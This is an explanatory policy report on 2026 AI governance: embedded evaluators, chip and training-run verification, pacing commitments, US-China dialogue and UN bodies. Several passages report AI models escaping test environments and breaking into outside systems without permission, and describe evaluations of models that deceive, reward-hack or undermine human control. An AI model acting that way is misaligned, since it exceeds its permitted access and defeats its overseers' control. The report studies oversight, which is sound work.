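Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The argument also applies to pauses, because an AI developer could stop releasing models while training stronger ones for its own use. Someone with access to the developer's internal systems would be much more likely to notice.

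Anthropic announced in October that it had given a team from METR employee-like access. The six team members have desks, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto what they publish, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess.

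METR has since published conclusions that were partly unfavorable to Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In its separate, heavily redacted assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether its own findings depended on that evidence, so readers could at least see where they had to take METR's word.

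Redaction would matter less in checking a pause, because an evaluator could report that a company had not started a large training run since a certain date without revealing how it trains models. Rivals would still have to trust the evaluator.

OpenAI followed in November with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own alignment or human control during training, in tests and when OpenAI uses them internally. OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the limits on its work (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week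 review of how well OpenAI's internal tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought OpenAI had fallen short of Altman's pledge. Apollo and Transluce are studying how models behave, and neither is responsible for confirming that OpenAI is keeping to an agreed pace. Both projects are also temporary, while someone checking a pause would have to stay until it ended.

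Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf objected that banks accept those supervisors because the government requires it and enforces the requirement with heavy fines. He thought Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse, was a closer comparison. He also expected that evaluators who earned a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees beside them would eventually apply to work for Anthropic.

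Independence rules can reduce these conflicts of interest, and OpenAI's terms include a cooling-off period, but such rules can't stop a company from withdrawing voluntary access. A company that intended to break a pause could remove the evaluators first, although that would warn its rivals. Amodei now wants the law to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company, which would answer the part of Karpf's objection about government force.

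### Checking training runs, chips and data centres

Governments that distrust each other need evidence that does not depend on a company's goodwill. The most promising source is hardware, because a large training run uses many chips and a lot of electricity.

Take a run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training, so the run needs

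10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds,

or about 2.9 million days of work for one chip. To finish in 90 days, the company needs about 32,000 chips. With cooling and other equipment, they draw roughly 45 megawatts, as much as more than 30,000 American homes. A site like that is hard to hide from satellites or the local power company. A run of 10²⁴ operations needs only about 320 chips, which would fit in an ordinary commercial building.

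| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of large training runs | Declared runs, and declarations that conflict with other records | Undeclared runs, and runs just below the reporting threshold |
| Tracking of chips | Large numbers of chips that have gone missing or moved | What the chips are doing, and chips that never entered the register |
| Inspection of data centres | The number of chips on site, their power use and, with access to records, their workload | Unknown sites, and training disguised as other work |
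| Evaluators inside companies | Internal plans, training runs and broken commitments | Projects that the company hides from them |

The methods work best together. A company can leave a run out of its report, but inspectors could use a chip register to see which data centres could have carried it out. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues described six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. If a cheat had an even chance of evading each of three independent checks, its chance of evading all three would be one in eight. But the researchers warned that engineers had yet to build or stress-test many of these technologies.

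Smuggling shows how hard it could be to track chips. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Their median estimate was 140,000, enough for four of the 90-day runs in the example if someone gathered the chips in a few places. A register that starts with newly made chips would not include them.

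Even with a complete register, inspectors would have to distinguish training from inference (answering users' requests), which can run on the same chips. Network traffic offers a clue, because training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while inference can run on small, separate groups. Reinforcement learning makes the two harder to tell apart, because much of its computing goes into having the model attempt tasks, which resembles ordinary use.

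Better algorithms also make cheating easier. If the compute needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, a training run that needs 32,000 chips today would need about 500 in four years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would therefore ban some AI research as well as cap training runs and track chips. A ban on research is much harder to verify than a limit on data centres, since a researcher can work out a better algorithm on paper.

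Pacing requires a different kind of check. Lifland and colleagues suggest requiring each company to spend, for example, at least 70% of its computing power on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research, which leaves 5% for everything else. Auditors inside the company would check this split. The company would publish nearly all the code and results from the work it counts as safety research, so that the auditors would not have to judge what qualifies. It would have little reason to pass off capabilities work as safety research, because competitors could copy it.

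### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. The company also promised to experiment with waiting 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones. Other research continues during the delay. No rival made the same commitment in the announcement, so this was close to the isolated pause Guterres had described ten weeks earlier.

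The AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group used a computer model of how AI progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research. It simulated progress with and without the delay and compared the dates on which AI reached a given capability. The group reported the median because many of the inputs are uncertain and the simulations produced a wide range of outcomes.

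The result is so small because the delay stops one training run, not the research around it. Staff can keep developing better methods with existing models and use those methods when pretraining starts in January. Two to three days is 5% to 7% of six weeks, so the estimate is equivalent to research continuing at about 94% of its usual speed during the delay. Lifland thought the model slightly underestimated the effect. The model also can't measure how much safer Anthropic's next system will be if staff use the six weeks well, which was the delay's stated purpose.

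The 14-day wait is shorter but could matter more, because it would apply to every new frontier model and so would repeatedly slow AI's improvement of AI. Lifland estimated that applying it throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same AI Futures model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months, because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. That is far less than the year or two Amodei hoped to gain. But this estimate and the earlier one come from the same model, so they would share any mistake in its assumptions.

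In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) judged Anthropic's offer of a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the offer to slowing down to 85. Even if there were six more generations of models before AI reached a critical level, which he called an optimistic guess, the waits would total only 84 days.

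### Whether a lone pause is worth making

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly because it feared handing the lead to less careful developers. Felstead quotes its later warning that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. A company that stopped alone would also lose revenue and perhaps researchers, and with them some of its influence over how others build AI. *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter from July, describes both companies and countries as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally.

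These costs depend on how long the pause is and how investors and customers react. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news of its six-week delay and proposed speed limit, according to Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. This is weak evidence of how investors would react to a longer pause, because it reflects one morning's trading and a six-week delay costs much less than a year-long pause.

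A lone pause can also be useful even if it doesn't delay the frontier by much. The company can use the time to improve its security and safeguards, which reduces the risk from its own models whatever its rivals do. The Hugging Face incident began at one company, and more careful work there might have prevented it. The race model in which only the winner's AI can cause a disaster omits this benefit.

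Rivals may also slow down a little without meaning to. Lifland and colleagues argue that a slowdown in the United States would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. A pause by a leading company could likewise slow the companies that copy it, though it would probably have much less effect on a close rival that makes its own discoveries.

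Setting an example has worked in part. Altman promised embedded evaluators on the same day as Amodei, and two months later OpenAI had four assessors, though with less access than he had promised. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than halting a training run, so this is only weak evidence that rivals would copy a pause. A voluntary pause could also help bring about a law by showing that the rule is workable. Lifland valued the 14-day wait partly as practice in using a waiting period.

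Guterres was right that an isolated pause does little to delay dangerous AI. His criticism is less convincing when a company pauses briefly to fix specific weaknesses in its own systems, since that can be worthwhile even if no other company pauses.

### Whether companies should set the pace at all

Some critics object mainly to the largest companies agreeing on a pace among themselves. Karpf argued that Amodei's proposals all benefited Anthropic and that letting the industry shape its own regulation was a mistake, however good its leaders' intentions. Nick Rowley, the lead lawyer in the antitrust suit, warned of AI spinning out of control if "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies governed its safety. Karpf wants government enforcement, while Rowley's clients want competition.

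The AI Futures Project's reason for distrusting companies' judgement is more general. A company weighing the risks and benefits of its own work has a stake in the answer. The project therefore supports giving the government power to block dangerous training and releases, even though it expects bitter disputes over individual decisions. It also wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt to negotiate a slowdown with China.

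Amodei accepts much of the case for government control. His proposed law would let the government block a model's release, as well as its training or use inside a company. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they have obeyed the law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed that liability is vital but not enough by itself. Such a law would apply to rivals in the same country whether or not they volunteered, and complying with it would not break antitrust law, but it would not bind developers in other countries.

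## National action, and cooperation between the United States and China

One country's laws cannot bind another country's developers, but how much this matters depends on the harm. Guterres said that neither AI nor its risks stop at borders. That is plainly true of cyberattacks, but much less true of biased hiring software.

### Which harms cross borders

A government can address some harms from AI without any other country's agreement. If an employer in Chicago screens job applications with AI that marks down older applicants, the employer, the applicants and the courts are all in the United States. The government can forbid employers to use the software or fine them for the results, even if a foreign company wrote it. New York City has required employers to commission bias audits of such tools since 2023. A regulator that distrusts the AI in a car or a medical scanner can likewise keep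 the product off its own market.

Cyberattacks are different because the attacker and the victim can be in different countries. In May 2017 a program called WannaCry locked computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. It exploited a Windows flaw that the US National Security Agency had used in secret until someone stole the agency's attack tool and published it. Britain and the United States blamed North Korea. British law could not have stopped the agency from losing the tool or North Korea from using it, although hospitals that had installed Microsoft's latest update were safe.

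AI systems have broken into other organisations' computers without anyone intending it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered outside systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar incidents, and one of OpenAI's involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Australia could investigate that breach, but OpenAI, the company that had to prevent another, was in California.

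Published model weights, the numbers that training produces, are even harder to contain because anyone can copy them, and neither the developer nor its government can recall the copies. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), so people anywhere with enough computing power can run it. Copies keep only the safeguards built into the weights, such as Moonshot's removal of cyberattack material from the training data. A filter on Moonshot's own servers does not affect copies running elsewhere.

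However, some harms cross borders without requiring an international agreement. Spam comes from all over the world, but email providers filter out most of it on arrival. A country needs help from others when a harm starts outside its jurisdiction and domestic protections aren't enough.

| Harm | What a country can do alone | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring and unsafe products | Almost everything, through bans, audits, liability and control of its own market | Little, beyond compatible standards that make trade easier |
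| Cyberattacks | Fix flaws, protect hospitals and power grids, prosecute attackers within its reach | Warnings of new attacks, and safeguards on foreign models |
| Misuse of published weights | Restrict what its own developers publish | Testing before publication wherever strong developers work |
| Engineered diseases | Check orders for synthetic DNA, prepare vaccines | The same checks abroad, because an epidemic spreads |
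| Loss of control | Require containment and monitoring at its own companies | The same at foreign companies, and a fast warning if a system escapes |

National rules still help with harms that cross borders. Suppose the United States and China each had an independent 5% chance per year of causing an AI disaster that would hurt both. The yearly chance of at least one disaster would be 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. If the United States cut its own risk to 1%, that chance would fall to 1 − (0.99 × 0.95), or about 6%. If both countries did so, it would fall to about 2%.

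These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Guterres called national action essential and coordination indispensable. In the example, the United States removes about two-fifths of the danger by acting alone, and most of the rest comes from China, which is outside its control. The example also supports his idea of starting with the leading AI powers, because two governments could remove most of the risk without waiting for the other 191 UN members.

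### The American position

Trump called the danger "a hoax" in the week of Guterres's press conference and said that the United States already had guardrails. When Xi visited later that month, Trump named the Justice Department as the main guardrail, according to Mills's *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (2026). *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (The New Indian Express, 2026) quoted his plans for the talks: "Super Intelligence (SI) will be a big topic", but "I want to leave it exactly where it is."

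Trump now calls AI in general "super intelligence", so American documents use that term for ordinary chatbots. Researchers usually reserve the nearly identical term "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people at almost everything.

Existing American law deals better with criminals who misuse AI than with companies that lose control of it. The Justice Department can prosecute people who use AI for hacking or fraud, and the threat of prison deters some of them. But the main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who knowingly or intentionally break into computers, so it is poorly suited to cases where a company's AI agents break in during a test and nobody meant them to. Victims can sue, but a lawsuit, like most prosecutions, comes after the damage.

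The administration has also done more than Trump's remarks suggest. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), an executive order in June called for the voluntary framework for early government access to frontier models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The analysis concluded that this amounted to a licensing system in practice.

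The United States can therefore stop a model quickly without a treaty or a new law. But because officials use this power case by case, it is harder for companies to plan around and for other governments to match. Using export controls is also in tension with Trump's dismissal of global rules, because those controls are meant to stop dangerous technology from spreading across borders, the same problem Guterres gave as his reason for coordination.

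### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Mascellino described four layers of control that companies should set up for frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including its cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also keep it from hacking into systems or entering them in unintended ways.
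2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord has no legal force, though its text allows for Congress or regulators to turn the measures into law later. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

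Such an accord is useful because it can start working long before an international agreement does. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force, partly because the United States and China have signed but not ratified it. The accord came 17 days after Amodei called for a slowdown, and both he and Zuckerberg, who had rejected that call, signed it. It covers training as well as release, so it addresses the kind of test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. American negotiators would also find it easier to ask China to accept outside auditors if American companies already had them.

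According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

Basu summed up the accord's terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, people inside OpenAI had seen the problem but lacked the power to make the company act. An outside auditor and an independent board committee could help, but the auditor reports to the company's own board, and the accord sets no legal penalty for ignoring the findings.

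The accord therefore does little to change the incentives in a race. A company that skimps on safety while its rivals are careful still gains time and customers, and risks only its reputation. The new commitments are modest for Anthropic, which had already promised to admit embedded evaluators. They would be a much bigger change for xAI, which had just received an F from the Future of Life Institute, but nobody outside xAI can make it keep them. The meetings on standards could also expose the companies to more antitrust claims, since a voluntary accord cannot exempt them from the Sherman Act.

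These weaknesses are a reason to put the four layers into law, but not to wait for a treaty before using them. A national accord and an international agreement can coexist, and governments can agree quickly when they are frightened. They adopted a convention on early warning of nuclear accidents in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. Guterres wanted countries to act on AI before a comparable disaster.

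### State, federal and European rules

American states have gone further than the federal government in regulating frontier AI. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describe the main state laws, which apply to the largest developers. The EU's rules apply to any company that offers a model above their computing threshold in Europe, wherever the company is based.

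| Law | Starts | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Duties similar to California's and New York's, with annual independent audits from 2028 |
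| EU, AI Act | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Test the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect it from theft |

The state laws mainly make companies disclose what they are doing. Starting in 2028, Illinois will also require the outside check that the White House accord left voluntary. The European Commission has stronger powers. It can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York.

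Europe shows that one jurisdiction can influence foreign developers without a treaty, as long as they want to sell there. Europe has less power over a company that stays out of its market or trains a dangerous model only for its own use.

By 4 December members of Congress had made three major proposals, none of which is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place.

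- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act does not set binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the government's approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if it became law in January 2027, they would not apply until the middle of 2028.

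The White House has proposed nearly the opposite. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI laws and proposals, summarises a plan that would override state AI laws and create no new regulatory bodies. If Congress adopted that plan without any of the three bills, the United States could be left with only voluntary promises in place of its state rules. If Congress passed the MONITOR Act or the SAFE AI Act, American officials would have domestic powers and could offer to match them with China's.

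### China's position

China's government speaks much more warmly about global rules. In October 2023 Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, which calls for AI to remain under human control, for testing based on a system's risk level, and for talks at the UN on an international institution to govern AI. It also opposes exclusive blocs and the use of technological monopolies or "unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt the AI supply chain, which was partly an objection to American controls on chips.

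China promotes these ideas at its annual World AI Conference in Shanghai, and Guterres spoke in the city in July 2026. At the 2025 conference Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China offered to host in Shanghai. His proposal emphasised both safety and access to AI for developing countries.

Xi expressed a similar view when he met Trump at the White House on 24 September 2026. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), he said that the two countries might compete on AI but could cooperate even more. He said they should draw on each other's strengths, "not guard against each other", and work together to prevent the misuse of AI, and that people must keep AI under control.

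Xi did not mention slowing development in these remarks, although Amodei and other industry leaders had called for it less than two weeks earlier. A Chinese spokesperson later called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the leaders had agreed to make good use of the dialogue and to prevent misuse together, The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026) reported. Neither official offered to slow development in these statements.

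Trump had said before the summit that leaving AI where it was "is China's position also". That is plausible if he meant the pace of development, since neither government had offered to slow down. But it poorly describes China's position on rules, because Xi was asking for more cooperation to control AI and Trump wanted no new guardrails.

China gives up little by supporting global rules as long as the United States rejects them, and rules against "coercive measures" would help it buy American chips. But its desire to keep AI under control is probably sincere too. The Communist Party has strong reasons to fear a technology it can't supervise, and China has required security assessments for many public chatbots since 2023. Those rules focus on content and on services for the public, so they do less to restrain a company training a powerful model for internal use.

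### The state visit and the hotline

The United States proposed an AI incident alert system to China on 20 September, four days after Guterres asked the leading AI powers to talk. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put the idea to Chinese officials in Manhattan and that chip export controls were not on the agenda. State visits take months to prepare, so the timing is not evidence that Guterres's appeal led to the proposal.

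China's commerce ministry described the two countries' exchange on AI as their first under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). American and Chinese officials had already met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Joe Biden, and ended without a joint statement. Putting AI into the trade talks gives it a regular place on the agenda, but also makes it easier for a tariff dispute to interrupt work on safety.

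Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. Each government later published its own account of the visit, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quoted the passages on AI from both.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| **Name** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| **Purpose** | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
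| **Next exchange** | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| **Channel** | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Apart from the name, the two accounts are almost identical, so the governments had evidently agreed on the wording. Neither account defines an incident or commits either government to any limit on AI. The difference in names may not matter, because Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI, but it could if American officials later took an "SI incident" to mean only one involving an extremely capable system.

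Mills reported that the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said there were "no specific new AI developments" from the meeting. That understates the significance of a new warning channel, but it is accurate in that the meeting produced no new rules. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

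The channel could be useful in an emergency. If an American company's AI agents escaped a test and attacked Chinese power stations, Chinese officials might mistake this for a deliberate attack by the United States. By calling promptly, American officials could explain what had happened, identify the model and tell Chinese engineers how to block it, which might prevent both damage and retaliation.

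For that to work, several people would have to act quickly. The company must notice the escape and tell the American government, officials must decide that it is serious enough to report, and someone in China must answer and believe them. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted in mid-November that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

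An international hotline also needs a national rule that requires companies to report incidents quickly. A company that used all of the 15 days California allows could leave the U.S. and Chinese governments uninformed for two weeks. New York's 72-hour limit would be better, but might still be too slow for an attack that spreads in minutes. Both laws also send the reports to state officials.

A crisis channel also needs people willing to talk. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined. A channel that both presidents have endorsed may be more likely to be used, but it won't be properly tested until one government has something embarrassing to report.

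### What followed in November

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described a broader dialogue. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, share ways to keep human judgement in command, and set up a direct channel for alerts. He also warned that their interests "will not always coincide". *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plan included no commitment to slow AI development.

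Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control at all times. Trump opposed global regulation that he thought could hold AI back at the same summit, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

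The clearest result concerned military decisions that use AI. Bessent said the next day that both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in them, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers many more decisions but requires less, because a person can be involved in a decision without having much control over it. For example, an officer may have only ten seconds to approve a target that a computer selected.

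BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi had agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety, which would come close to what Guterres asked for. But a report on a finance website is weak evidence of a major policy change, particularly when Trump publicly opposed global rules on the same day.

### Why each side fears a slowdown

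The United States and China have opposite worries about slowing AI development. American companies are ahead, so American officials fear that China would agree to slow down and then catch up by cheating, or by copying American methods while American companies waited. Chinese officials have reason to fear a slowdown that everyone observes, since it would preserve the American lead. Better verification would address the American worry but do little about the Chinese one.

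Amodei's plan has the same difficulty. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and he welcomed the incident hotline on those terms. He opposes stopping AI development partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. To a Chinese official, the plan means that China would accept limits on its AI while the United States continues to restrict China's supply of chips.

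There is a good safety argument for the export controls. If China has fewer advanced chips, American companies have a larger lead and can use some of it to test more carefully or slow down. If they slowed down without that lead, they could be overtaken by developers whom American regulators can't inspect.

But export controls may also make China more determined to win. The race model by Armstrong and colleagues includes both effects, with the leader's level of safety equal to its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4. If export controls increase the lead to 0.3 and change nothing else, safety rises to 0.6. If they also increase enmity to 0.9, safety falls to 0.33. Nobody has measured these quantities for the United States and China, so nobody can use the model to determine whether the controls help. The model does show that a larger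 lead is not enough by itself, since the American companies must also use it for safety.

Export controls on chips also affect later agreements. The United States could relax some of them in return for limits that inspectors can check. But the controls encourage China to make its own chips and smugglers to hide foreign ones, and both would make it harder to compile the complete register of chips that inspectors would need.

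So far the two governments have kept the subjects separate. This made the hotline easier to agree on, because neither had to give up its position on chips, but it left the main dispute unresolved. In *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts told CNA that new American curbs on AI chips were among the threats to the countries' improved relations. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that disagreements over AI chips and export controls remained in Shenzhen.

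### Measured against Guterres's request

Guterres asked the countries with the most advanced AI to establish contact, exchange information and agree on common guardrails. The United States and China have done the most on contact. They have held a dialogue, promised more talks and agreed on an emergency channel, although AI was already part of their diplomacy before he spoke.

The United States and China have made a start on exchanging information. An alert about an escaped system would be valuable, and shared testing methods could eventually help the two countries agree on what counts as dangerous. But officials have strong reasons to withhold the most important details. An American warning about a new kind of cyberattack might show China how to carry it out, and a Chinese report of a failed safety test might reveal how advanced a secret model was. The two countries are therefore likely to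 start by sharing information about accidents they both want to contain, rather than about the capabilities that make them fear each other.

The United States and China have done much less on common guardrails. The understanding about military decisions is a shared principle, but Bessent announced no way to check it, and it doesn't cover how companies train or release civilian models. A hotline helps only after something has gone wrong. Guterres also wanted rules to make such incidents less likely, but the American president had told the other leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed them.

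## What the United Nations can do about AI

By early December 2026 the United States and China had not agreed on rules for civilian AI, and Guterres wanted the UN to prepare a wider agreement. The UN can gather evidence, bring governments together and host negotiations, but it can't make a major power accept rules, because its 1945 founding treaty gave the strongest members a veto.

### What the UN can order and what it can afford

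UN members can adopt common measures on AI in three ways.

- **A General Assembly resolution** can set up a body, commission a report or launch negotiations. It passes by majority vote, but what it asks of governments is only a recommendation.
- **A Security Council decision** can bind every member, and the Council can back it with sanctions. It needs nine of the 15 votes, and the United States, China, Russia, France or Britain can veto it.
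- **A treaty** negotiated at the UN binds only the countries that ratify it.

The Security Council could order a small country to shut down a dangerous AI project, but the United States and China could each veto such an order against themselves. Almost all the leading AI developers are in countries with a veto, so the UN's strongest power is least useful against the projects that pose the greatest risk.

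The Council also has practical weaknesses. *Aware but Unwired*, a study from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, argues that the Council's founders designed it for threats from identifiable actors, whereas AI involves private companies and attacks that are hard to trace. The Council has no regular access to technical experts, and its permanent members don't agree enough to create a dedicated AI body. The study recommends using existing tools better, for instance by holding recurring briefings. It also predicts that repeated debates will slowly contribute to customary international law, the rules that bind states because states generally follow them and believe they must. This is a weak restraint while the country with the most advanced AI openly rejects global rules.

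The UN is also short of money. Lederer reported that the United States has not paid billions of dollars it owes to the UN's regular and peacekeeping budgets. The regular budget for 2026 is about $3.45 billion, roughly 4% of what Anthropic raised in its initial public offering. A UN inspectorate would need computing power to test models and would have to compete for engineers with AI companies, which pay far more.

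### How the UN's AI bodies arose

Guterres appointed a 39-member advisory body on AI in October 2023. In its final report, in September 2024, the body recommended a scientific panel and a regular dialogue among governments, but not an international AI agency. The same month, the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement in which governments promised to set up the panel and the dialogue. The Compact was part of the Pact for the Future, which Russia tried to amend at the last minute to stress that the UN must not interfere in countries' domestic affairs. The Assembly created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025 without a vote.

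Choosing the Panel's members was more contentious. After an open call drew more than 2,600 candidates, Guterres nominated 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. No more than two could share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff could not serve. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed them for three years by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American delegate called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The United States has no veto in the Assembly, so its objection did not stop the Panel from starting work.

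The Panel presents an annual report to the Dialogue, according to UN News (2025). It can also write shorter briefs, and in November it released one on helping countries build AI expertise. The Dialogue ends with a summary by its co-chairs, so governments don't have to agree on a text. Both the Panel and the Dialogue deal only with civilian AI. Johnson reported in *From AI to ‘killer robots’* that the second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027.

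### How Guterres's position changed

Guterres first raised AI in the General Assembly in 2017. His speeches and remarks over the 14 months to November 2026 show which parts of the September warning were new.

| Occasion | His main requests on AI |
|---|---|
| Security Council, 24 September 2025 | Human control over the use of force, coherent global rules, protection from disinformation, help for poorer countries |
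| Global Dialogue in Geneva, 6 July 2026 | Common baselines and tests for frontier systems, a child safety pledge, human decisions in courts and hospitals, disclosure of AI's environmental costs |
| World AI Conference in Shanghai, 17 July 2026 | AI capacity in developing countries, safety standards that cross borders, clean power for data centres |
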